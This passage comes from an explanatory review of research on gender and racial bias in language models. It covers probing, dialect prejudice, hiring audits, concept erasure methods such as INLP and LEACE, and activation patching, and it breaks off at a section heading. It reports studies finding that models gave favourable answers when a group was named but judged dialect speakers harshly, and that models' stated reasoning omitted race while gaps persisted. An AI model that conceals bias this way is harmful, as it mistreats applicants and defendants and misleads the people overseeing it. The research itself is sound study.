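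Retraining also strengthened the link between the probe and behaviour. Across the biography models, compression explained only about 5% of the variation in the sum of the TPR gaps before retraining, but 45% afterwards. In a second language model, DeBERTa, the figure rose less, from 0% to 20%. Compression was apparently a poor guide to the outputs before retraining partly because the last layer had masked some of the bias.

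Subsampling looks more effective here than in the experiment by Steed and colleagues, where balancing the biographies barely changed the gaps. The choice of measure probably explains part of the difference. In Orgad and colleagues' results, the correlation with the share of women fell by more than half, but the sum of the gaps fell by only a third. Steed and colleagues also deleted the gendered words before balancing the data, and it is unclear how much that mattered.

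Retraining on biased data is a limited test because the data itself can teach the association. The return of the bias shows that the vectors contain enough information to support it, but not that the language model had kept a stereotype about surgeons. A useful control would be to retrain the classifier on top of a RoBERTa with random parameters, from which a probe can also read gender, and measure how much bias appears. Another would be to retrain on balanced data for a different task, where the new labels could not easily explain any bias that appeared.

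Debiasing can make a bias easier to extract from a model. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied dataset shortcuts, not societal bias. One task is to classify whether one sentence implies another, and BERT often learns to predict that it does whenever the first sentence contains the words of the second. To discourage this, the researchers trained a weaker model to use the shortcut, then gave less weight to examples that the weaker model classified easily. With the most successful method, accuracy on one set of sentences where the shortcut fails rose from 6.5% to 57.6%, but the shortcut's compression score, which is higher when the shortcut is easier to extract, also rose, from 3.2 to 4.7. In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, models that resisted the shortcut better tended to make it easier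 to extract, though each correlation rests on only six to eight models. A possible explanation is that a model has to detect where a shortcut applies in order to avoid it. Mendelson and Belinkov say that greater extractability is not necessarily bad. Orgad and colleagues found that the extractability of gender rose with some debiasing methods and fell with others.

### Asking for the same judgement in another form

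A model may also have learned to give unbiased answers only when a question makes the group obvious. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking about African Americans in two ways. Overt prompts named the group, while covert prompts quoted a tweet in either African American English or Standardized American English and asked what its writer was like. In the stricter version of the test, the two tweets had the same meaning. For example, one might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy".

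The researchers calculated which adjectives became more probable after the tweets in African American English. They then compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with it. The table gives the average favourability of the adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names the group | −0.22 | 1.05 |
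| Uses only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

GPT-3.5's top adjectives included "brilliant" and "passionate" when the prompt named African Americans, but "lazy" and "aggressive" when the prompt contained only text in African American English. For the dialect prompts, the small change in favourability from GPT-3 was not statistically significant. Dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. Across the models, the conviction rate for an unspecified crime was 68.7% when the defendant's statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standardized American English.

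Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback taught the models to conceal their prejudice. The results fit this explanation, but comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 is not a controlled test of feedback, because these commercial models may differ in other ways. The comparison does show that improvement on the overt prompts is weak evidence of improvement on the covert ones.

The newest model in that study dates from 2023. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small commercial model from OpenAI. Each model rated the tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, from 1 to 5. In one condition it rated each tweet separately, and in the other it rated both versions side by side. For each trait, the effect size was

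d = average difference between the two ratings / standard deviation of the differences

When all three models rated each tweet separately, they scored the tweets in African American English lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones, though often by a small amount. The differences generally grew when the models rated tweets side by side, and in DeepSeek-V3 the average effect size increased by about 52%. This matters for hiring and similar decisions, where an employer is likely to have a model compare candidates.

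Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from Llama. They recorded its ratings of the Standardized American English tweets, shown separately, and fine-tuned it to give the African American English versions the same ratings. When Llama again rated the tweets separately, the differences shrank for about half the traits. When it rated the two versions side by side, the bias lessened for some traits but worsened for others.

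The fine-tuning may have changed how the model answers one kind of question and left the underlying association in place. Or the model may have learned too little from the fine-tuning to apply it to a new format, since all its training examples were separate ratings. Adding side-by-side examples for some of the traits to the fine-tuning data and testing the model on the others would help distinguish these explanations. The side-by-side format may also ask a slightly different question. A model that sees two versions of the same message has little to compare except the wording, which could enlarge the differences in its ratings. Those larger differences would still be harmful in a hiring system, but they would not mean that the separate ratings had concealed a bias of the same size.

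The study also complicates the distinction between overt and covert prejudice. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in did not reliably make the ratings fairer, and in side-by-side comparisons it made two of the three models more biased. This need not contradict Hofmann and colleagues, whose overt prompts asked about African Americans as a group. Kondapally and colleagues instead added a dialect label to a tweet the model was already given. A model could easily give favourable answers about a group and still rate its members' speech harshly.

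Testing several question formats is useful for gender bias as well. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested debiased models on five benchmarks that include sentence comparisons, multiple-choice questions and coreference. Fine-tuning on examples of unbiased reasoning gave modest and inconsistent improvements. Having the model revise its own answers by a set procedure worked much better, but without fine-tuning, the improvement depends on repeating the procedure each time someone uses the model.

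### Comparing models of different generations

Changing a test's format can expose a bias that another test missed, but neither that nor an audit that compares finished models can show which part of training produced the bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. The two candidates in a pair differed only in their names, which were distinctively Black or distinctively White, and the model decided whether to invite each one to a phone interview.

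GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The racial gap was therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

in favour of White candidates, somewhat more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment had found among large American employers. Every model from 2024 or later had either no significant gap or one in favour of Black candidates, which reached 3.01 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Within OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White candidates to 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in GPT-4o-mini, and then to almost zero in GPT-5.4-mini. The gender gap also changed direction, from favouring men in GPT-3.5-turbo to favouring women in most later models.

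An average gap can hide how often names change a model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers for the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but many of these differences cancelled out in the average.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later fine-tuning and preference training first reversed the racial bias and then brought it closer to zero. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their pretraining text, size and architecture. For example, the gap was 3.01 points in the audit's Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.16 points in a later Llama model with 70 billion, and the audit cannot separate the effect of size from that of the newer version. Human feedback alone cannot explain the reversal either, because Hofmann and colleagues describe an earlier version of GPT-3.5 as already trained with it. GPT-3.5-turbo is also the only model from 2023,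 so the claim of a change between generations depends heavily on one system.

To test what changed the racial gap, a researcher could fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on examples about fair treatment and other copies on the same number of unrelated examples, using several seeds for each. If the gap changed only in the first group, the fair-treatment examples would be a cause. The first two checks could then show whether the original association was still available in the representations. Repeating the audit with dialect in place of names would also be useful, since a model that treats names equally may still respond to how an applicant writes.

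### When the remaining information is legitimate

Group information in a model is not in itself evidence of bias. A model uses gender information to choose pronouns, and much of the information that correlates with gender also helps with other ordinary tasks. When Orgad and colleagues looked for words that still indicated gender in scrubbed biographies of nurses, they found that "midwife" pointed to women, while "emergency" and "mental" pointed to men. A system that matches nurses to vacancies should be able to tell a midwife from an emergency nurse, even though the distinction also reveals something about gender.

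The objection is a good reason not to conclude that an intervention failed just because a probe succeeds. The classifier trained on subsampled biographies produced much less stereotypical gaps even though its vectors still contained a lot of gender information. If its owner never retrains it or uses it for anything else, those gaps matter more than what a probe can recover.

Legitimate information can still support an illegitimate decision, and the owner may not control how others use the model. The relevant test is to retrain a debiased model and an untreated one in the same way, then compare their bias. If both become equally biased, the intervention offers little protection when someone reuses the model, whatever the information is for. What the probe predicts also matters. Predicting a person's gender from a biography that contains "she" is unremarkable, but predicting "female" from the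 word "nurse" in a sentence with the pronoun hidden is closer to detecting the stereotype itself.

A model may need to recognise African American English to understand it, but that does not justify rating a writer as less intelligent for using it when the meaning is the same. The dialect results establish that dialect affects the model's judgement, but only editing the model's representations could identify which one is responsible.

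## Erasing a concept from the representations

A probe can detect gender in a model's vectors even if the model never uses it to classify biographies. Concept erasure tests whether the model uses it. A researcher erases gender from the vectors while the model runs and compares its predictions with and without the erasure. If the model correctly classifies more female surgeons after the erasure, gender information, or something erased along with it, was affecting its predictions.

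The test works best on a finished model. When Steed and colleagues removed gender directions from RoBERTa's word vectors before fine-tuning, the model could relearn the association from the biographies it was fine-tuned on. A model edited after training can't relearn it unless someone retrains part of the model.

### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

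1. Train a linear probe to predict gender. For each vector x, the probe computes a score w · x, where w is the probe's own list of weights, and predicts "female" if the score is high enough.
2. Remove the part of every vector that lies along w:

   x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors and remove its direction as well.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common gender.

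Suppose w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1). Then w · x = 10 and ‖w‖² = 25, so the edited vector is (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The old probe now gives it a score of 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, and it gives every other edited vector the same score. (The vectors with a score of zero make up the probe's nullspace, which gives the method its name.)

One round of INLP makes the first probe useless, but a newly trained probe can usually still predict gender because several directions usually carry some information about it. Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten directions that INLP had learned with ten that people had chosen, such as the difference between "he" and "she". A linear classifier could still tell male-leaning words from female-leaning ones with 80.7% accuracy after they removed the chosen directions from a set of word embeddings, compared with 54.4% after they removed the learned ones.

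After 35 rounds, accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. INLP also did better than earlier methods on some of the tests that Gonen and Goldberg had used to find hidden bias. The most gendered words no longer formed separate male and female clusters, and the associations measured by WEAT were no longer significant. But the correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

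Ravfogel and colleagues then applied INLP to BERT's vectors for the biographies, using 300 probes. The root mean square of the TPR gaps across the 28 occupations fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### Removing the concept in one step

Many rounds of projection can remove a lot besides gender. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*, makes the smallest edit that achieves the same aim. It replaces each vector x with

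r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

The symbols have the following meanings:

- E[X] is the average vector over the dataset.
- W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and their entries are uncorrelated. If Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the entries, W is the pseudoinverse of its square root. (A pseudoinverse is a version of the inverse that exists for every matrix.)
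- P is a projection that keeps only the part of a whitened vector that is correlated with the concept. Formally, it projects onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ contains the covariances between the vector's entries and the concept labels Z.
- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, and it converts the result back to the original scale.

The formula therefore centres the vector, whitens it, picks out the part that correlates with gender, undoes the whitening and subtracts that part from the original.

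With two groups, it simplifies. Let δ be the average vector for women minus the average vector for men. As long as Σ_XX has an ordinary inverse, the edit is

r(x) = x − s(x) δ, where s(x) = δᵀΣ_XX⁻¹(x − E[X]) / (δᵀΣ_XX⁻¹δ)

The number s(x) is a linear estimate of how strongly a text leans towards women. If the groups are the same size, it averages +½ for women and −½ for men. Subtracting s(x)δ then moves each group's average representation half of δ towards the other, so the two averages meet.

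Belrose and colleagues prove that if every group has the same average vector, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, and that the converse also holds. The guarantee covers every convex loss, including the standard losses for training linear classifiers. It holds because a linear probe's average score for a group depends only on the group's average vector, so groups with the same average vector also have the same average score. Any variation in the scores within a group can only raise a convex loss or leave it unchanged.

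For two groups, LEACE removes at most one dimension. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, it reduced the combined TPR gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Suppose a representation is a single number, which is +2 or −2 for one group and +0.5 or −0.5 for the other, with each value equally likely. Both groups average zero, so LEACE leaves the numbers unchanged. A logistic regression probe gives the number zero weight and assigns everyone a probability of 50%. But a probe that first takes the absolute value gets 2 for everyone in the first group and 0.5 for everyone in the second, so a threshold of 1.25 separates the groups perfectly.

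The example also shows that the guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. The rule "first group if the number is above 1" is linear and classifies three of the four values correctly. Logistic regression would not produce this rule, because some of the rule's scores would be confidently wrong, but a person could set the threshold by hand.

A neural network can easily compute absolute values. Many networks contain units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, and two of these are enough, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If a researcher erases gender halfway through a language model, the later layers could recover it with similar nonlinear operations. Erasing it just before a linear output layer is safer, because that layer can only compute weighted sums of its inputs.

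INLP has the same weakness. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from the word embeddings had fallen to 49.3%, but a small neural network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same embeddings, so a researcher who had tried only that classifier would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

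Linear information can also remain within a single occupation, even when none is left across the whole dataset. Take the earlier example in which 40% of the men and 10% of the women are surgeons. Suppose an edit removes every average difference between women and men who have the same occupation. All surgeons then have the same average vector, a, and everyone else has another, b. The averages by gender are

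men: 0.4a + 0.6b

women: 0.1a + 0.9b

These differ by 0.3(a − b), so they are equal only if a = b, and then the vectors contain no linear information about who is a surgeon. An edit that equalises the overall averages must therefore either destroy that information or leave a gender difference among surgeons, among the others, or in both groups. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for any two-way task associated with a two-way attribute. They also applied LEACE to the vectors of four image models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes, and found that these within-group differences, called conditional leakage, persisted in all four models.

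In the biographies, a TPR gap compares women and men who have the same occupation, but erasure across the whole dataset equalizes every linear classifier's average scores for women and men overall. This is closer to independence than to separation, and it does not guarantee that a classifier will recognize female and male surgeons equally often. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, the combined gap rose from 0.084 to 0.158, about 65% of the way back to its original value.

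Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem. When they applied INLP to the biographies, they trained each round's gender probe only on people from one randomly chosen profession. Their procedure also retrains the last layer after the erasure, but the gap was only 0.095. The gap may be smaller than with LEACE because they erased gender within professions, or simply because they removed up to 300 dimensions instead of one, which also reduced accuracy more.

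A probe's failure is informative only on new data. LEACE equalises the averages in the sample used to fit it, so a fully trained linear probe must score at chance on that sample, as He and colleagues point out. On other biographies the averages will differ slightly, and a probe might succeed.

### Testing whether a model uses a concept

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned erasure into a general test of whether a model uses a property. They removed a property, such as part of speech (noun, verb and so on), from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy at detecting a property did not reliably predict how much removing it hurt the model.

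Almost any edit to a neural network makes it perform worse, so the test needs a matched control. The usual control removes the same number of random directions. If part of speech has 18 categories, the control removes 18 random directions from the same layer. Only the difference between the two results counts as evidence that the model uses part of speech.

Erasing random directions as a control matches the number of dimensions removed but not necessarily the size of the change. A random direction in a vector with many dimensions may carry little information, while the directions for a major property probably account for more of the variation. A stricter control could erase an unrelated property whose removal changes the vectors by the same amount.

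INLP is a particular problem here because it may remove too much. According to Belrose and colleagues, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in theory and in experiments that INLP damages parts of the vectors that are useful and unrelated to the target concept.

This kind of damage can arise when a probe uses features that merely correlate with the concept. Suppose the first entry of a vector represents gender and the second represents nursing. Because more women are nurses, the average is (1, 0.5) for women and (−1, −0.5) for men. A probe that follows the difference between the averages points along (2, 1). Projecting out this direction turns (0, 1), a vector that represents only nursing, into (−0.4, 0.8). The nursing signal is weaker, and some of it has moved into the entry for gender. If the model's predictions about nurses then change, the model may have been using gender, or it may just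 have lost information about nursing. LEACE can't avoid this problem entirely, because any feature with different averages for women and men has to change.

Repeated projection makes the damage worse. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each projection shortens the vectors, which would eventually shrink to zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings with a single projection along the difference between the group averages. The single projection blocked linear probes about as well and changed the words' neighbours less. INLP gave better WEAT scores, but most of its effects appeared after linear probes had stopped working. Those later effects are therefore weak evidence that INLP removed subtler forms of gender bias.

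Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, editing one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still did not fully block linear probes, while LEACE removed 17. The two methods led to different conclusions about where part of speech matters. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. Probes read part of speech best from earlier layers, so the layer where information is easiest to read may not be the one where it has the most influence.

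They also erased part of speech from every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. An edit to one layer changes the vectors that reach the next, so they fitted LEACE one layer at a time, using the vectors produced after editing the earlier layers. In LLaMA 7B, the error in predicting text was 0.69 bits per byte both without edits and with random directions removed. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that makes larger changes. A model that used only how common each token is would have an error of 2.90. Language models clearly rely on part of speech, but a researcher who used only SAL would greatly overestimate how much.

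### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

The test for societal bias is whether erasing a group attribute changes how a model treats people. Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this test to hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

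The models looked fair with simple prompts. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. With details about Meta, the gap was between 6 and 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gao and colleagues also found gaps in newer models, mostly in the same direction.

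None of the four instructions reliably removed the gaps. Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta setting, but the gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the explanations. Deleting all the language about diversity from Meta's description didn't remove the gaps, so that language can't be the whole cause.

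Karvonen and Marks then edited the representations of four open models. They took the average vectors for two groups, such as Black and White candidates, from a separate set of artificial scenarios. They divided the difference between these averages by the standard deviation of each entry and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. The edit moves every vector v to this midpoint:

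v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

They did this for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer. Setting the position along u to zero instead worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may lie far from the values a model normally produces, while the midpoint lies between two ordinary ones.

After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The table shows two possible costs. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring prompts:

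| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Correcting bias can't fully explain the rise in acceptance for Gemma-3 12B, though Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. If the edit had only raised the less favoured group to the level of the other, overall acceptance would have risen by half the gap. The largest gap for any single combination of model, company details and instruction was about 15 points, so the rise should have been at most 7.5 points, but it was 13.5. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general. Moving the vectors by the same amount along random directions would show how much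 of that leniency any disturbance of this size would cause.

The strongest evidence that the edit affected race itself comes from a version of the experiment that replaced candidates' names with membership of a college's alumni network. Candidates linked to the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse had an advantage over candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, even though the artificial scenarios had nothing to do with colleges. The models therefore seem to represent names and colleges partly along the same direction and use it in their decisions. An edit to the résumés would have had to deal with each proxy cue separately.

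Nguyen and Tan (2025), whom Karvonen and Marks cite, had less success when they removed a representation of race from two smaller models. Bias fell by about half, and the edit did not carry over well to prompts with a different format. The four open models that Karvonen and Marks edited date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may represent race differently. They say they aimed to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, without necessarily erasing every representation of them, so the edited models may still represent both.

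### Nonlinear erasure

To block nonlinear probes as well, a method must make the whole distribution of vectors the same for women and men, not just the average. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can do this without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to limit the damage with a pair of small neural networks. The first, an encoder, turns each vector x into a code z. The second, a decoder, rebuilds the vector from z and a gender label c. Training minimises

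(error in rebuilding x from z and c) + λ × (dependence between z and c)

The first term rewards a code that keeps everything needed to rebuild the vector. The decoder gets gender from the label, so the code doesn't need to contain it, and the second term penalises the code if it does. The code z is the erased representation. To change a person's apparent gender instead of erasing it, one gives the decoder the opposite label.

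If the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of gender, no probe can do better than chance. In practice, training achieves neither exactly. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, the best of several probes recovered gender with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "male". A profession probe reached about 74% accuracy, compared with about 61% for the most effective earlier method at the same level of erasure.

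For the present question, a more revealing experiment is one in which Simai and colleagues changed the gender in Llama-2-7B's vectors. They added a short cue to the end of each biography and took the vector that the model uses to predict the next token. They edited it towards the opposite gender and checked whether the model now gave more probability to words for that gender. They also trained fresh probes on the edited vectors to recover the original gender and the profession. For comparison, they tested three existing steering methods, which change a model's behaviour by shifting its vectors:

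| Edit | Predicts the new gender | Probe recovers the profession | Probe recovers the original gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean matching | 81.4% | 56.2% | 93.8% |
| Activation addition | 92.6% | 56.2% | 99.3% |
| Mean and covariance matching | 90.2% | 54.4% | 89.1% |
| New method | 99.2% | 49.5% | 63.3% |

All three existing methods usually changed the predicted gender, but the original gender became easier to recover. This may be because the edit pushes the vectors for women and men in opposite directions, which a probe can learn to recognise. Testing only the model's next-word predictions would not reveal that the original gender had become easier to recover.

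The new method removed much more information about the original gender, although the remaining accuracy of 63.3% is still well above chance. It also lowered the profession probe's accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, because some information about professions is also information about gender. Another part probably comes from rebuilding the vector imperfectly. Replacing the vector at every step of a longer text caused these small errors to accumulate and made the text much less fluent.

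### Combining the probe with the behaviour

These experiments need two measurements after each edit. One is whether a fresh probe can recover the concept on new data. The probe has to be fresh because an old one can fail merely because the edit removed its particular direction, as in the first round of INLP. The other is how far the bias in the model's behaviour changed, relative to a matched control. Together they give four combinations:

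| Fresh probe | Bias falls | Bias stays |
|---|---|---|
| At chance | The model probably used the information | The model did not use it, or obtained it in another form or from elsewhere |
| Above chance | The edit affected a part that the model used, but other information remains | The edit was incomplete, so the result says little about use |

The top-left result is the clearest, but its reliability depends on the control. If erasing gender from the biographies also removes information about midwifery, the gaps for nurses may shrink because of that loss. Checking accuracy for each occupation would help, as would erasing a different attribute that is equally correlated with the occupations.

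The steering methods on Llama-2-7B fit the bottom-left result if the predicted gender counts as the behaviour. The edit was effective for the layer that takes the vector as input, but a new classifier could still use the gender information that remained. LEACE on the biographies also partly fits this result. It prevents a linear probe from detecting gender over the whole dataset, but the gap largely returned when the classifier could learn new weights.

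In the bottom-right case, one should try a stronger edit before drawing any conclusion. The top-right case is the easiest to misread. It can mean that the model doesn't use gender, but it can also mean that the probe was too weak to detect it, as with the support vector machine that missed what a small neural network could extract. The model's later layers may extract gender in the same nonlinear way.

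The model may also have a redundant pathway, a second route by which the same information reaches the output. Suppose a researcher erases gender from the vector for the last token of a biography, halfway through the model. The vectors for earlier words such as "she" and "husband" are unchanged, and later layers can copy gender from them back into the last vector. Simai and colleagues edited only the final layer of Llama-2-7B for a similar reason. They note that attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens) partly undoes edits to earlier layers.

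Either of two pathways may be enough to sustain a bias, as with pretraining and the task data in Steed and colleagues' toxicity classifier. Erasing only one at a time can make both look irrelevant, so a researcher needs to erase them separately and then together.

When the pathways are unknown, researchers can edit every layer and every token, as Karvonen and Marks did. This closes most of the alternative routes, so any bias that remains is much stronger evidence that the model relies on something else. But if the bias disappears, such a broad edit doesn't show which part of the model was responsible. Finding out requires narrower edits, for example to single layers, attention heads or neurons.

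## Locating the components that carry the bias

To find which part of a model is responsible for a bias, researchers change one component at a time. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the vector at each token separately. Each of the MLP's thousands of neurons multiplies its own fixed vector by a coefficient that depends on the input, then adds the result to the token's vector. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in this work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

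### Activation patching

An activation is a component's output for a particular input. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, were the first to use it to look for gender bias in GPT-2. For the prompt "The nurse said that", the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word.
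2. Run the model on a matched sentence, "The man said that", and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
3. Run the model on the nurse sentence again, but replace that head's activation with the saved one.
4. Compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" with those from the first run.

Vig and colleagues measure bias by the ratio y = p(he) / p(she). For the nurse, the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. For the man, it gave 31.5% and 2.4%, so y was about 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in y:

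total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The indirect effect of a component is the proportional change when only that component's activation comes from the other sentence:

indirect effect = y(nurse, patched) / y(nurse) − 1

If patching one head raised "he" to 4.2% and lowered "she" to 20%, y would be 0.21 and the head's indirect effect would be 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5. The direct effect covers the routes that bypass the head. To measure it, one changes "nurse" to "man" but keeps the head's activation from the nurse sentence.

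These terms come from causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug might cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them might also affect the disease. A researcher can run the same model on both sentences, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

A small share of GPT-2's components accounted for much of the gender effect. Some components amplified one another, so their joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. Still, the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in a nonlinear model. The effects were larger in larger models.

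Because "man" is male by definition, the patch finds components that carry gender from the subject of a sentence to the pronoun. The model also needs those components to continue "The king said that" with "he". A matched sentence about a carpenter would come closer to isolating the stereotype. For the same reason, a total effect of zero would not mean that a model is fair. A competent model with no stereotype about nurses would have y = 1 for the nurse and might still have y = 13.1 for the man, for a total effect of 12.1.

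### Fine-tuning only the components found

If patching finds the components responsible for a bias, training just those components should reduce it. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*. They searched the attention heads of GPT-2 small, using 5,083 sentences like the one about the nurse. They reasoned that the last word of such a sentence ("that") has no gender, so a head must move gender information there from an earlier word.

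The results of three search methods had five attention heads in common. The first method, activation patching, selected the ten heads with the largest indirect effects. The second tested the connections between components and removed those that made no difference. The third learned a weight for every head, optimized to change the pronoun as much as possible while altering few heads and having little effect on the other predictions.

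The heads that Chintam and colleagues found were mostly in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the prompts explain the difference, because the earlier search had used WinoBias and similar coreference sentences. The location of "gender bias" in GPT-2 may therefore depend on the sentences researchers use to look for it.

They then fine-tuned different parts of the model on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, using five random seeds. The first three columns of the table show the average improvement on each bias measure relative to the original model. The last column shows the increase in perplexity, which measures error in predicting ordinary text.

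| Part fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Search prompts | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −1.4% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 44.2% |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| Ten random heads | −0.2% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 17.0% |
| Ten heads from patching | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 16.6% |
| Ten heads from learned weights | 4.8% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 17.5% |

On CrowS-Pairs, the choice of heads clearly mattered. On WinoBias, random heads did slightly better than the heads the search selected, and the last four attention layers did much better than either. Fine-tuning ten heads also damaged the model's general ability much less than fine-tuning the whole model, but this was equally true of random heads, so the smaller damage came from training fewer parameters rather than from the search.

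### A fast approximation for connections

To find which later components use a head's output, researchers patch edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Patching the head itself does not reveal this. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and 542,257 in Llama-3 8B. Testing each edge exactly takes a separate run of the model, which *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes can be very slow.

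Edge attribution patching, a method from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effects of all the edges together. Let L be the bias score on the original prompt. The exact importance of an edge is

|L(with the edge's activation from the matched prompt) − L|

For an edge from component A to component B, the approximation is

score(A → B) = |∇_B L · (a_original − a_matched)|

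Here a_original and a_matched are A's activations on the two prompts, and ∇_B L is the gradient, the rate at which L changes with each number that B receives. If the difference in activations is (0.5, −1.0) and the gradient is (0.2, −0.1), the score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.2, so patching this edge should change the bias score by about 0.2. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the calculation needs only two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

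The approximation assumes that the effect of a patch is proportional to the change in the activation. If the bias score hardly responds to a small change in an activation but responds strongly to a large one, the gradient will be close to zero and the method will miss the edge. A later refinement reduces this error by combining gradients from several points between the two activations. Syed and colleagues found that even without this refinement, the approximation identified circuits (sets of edges responsible for a behaviour) better than the exact automated method it imitates. They call this surprising and recommend running the approximation first, then the exact method on the remaining edges.

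### "Us versus them" in four models

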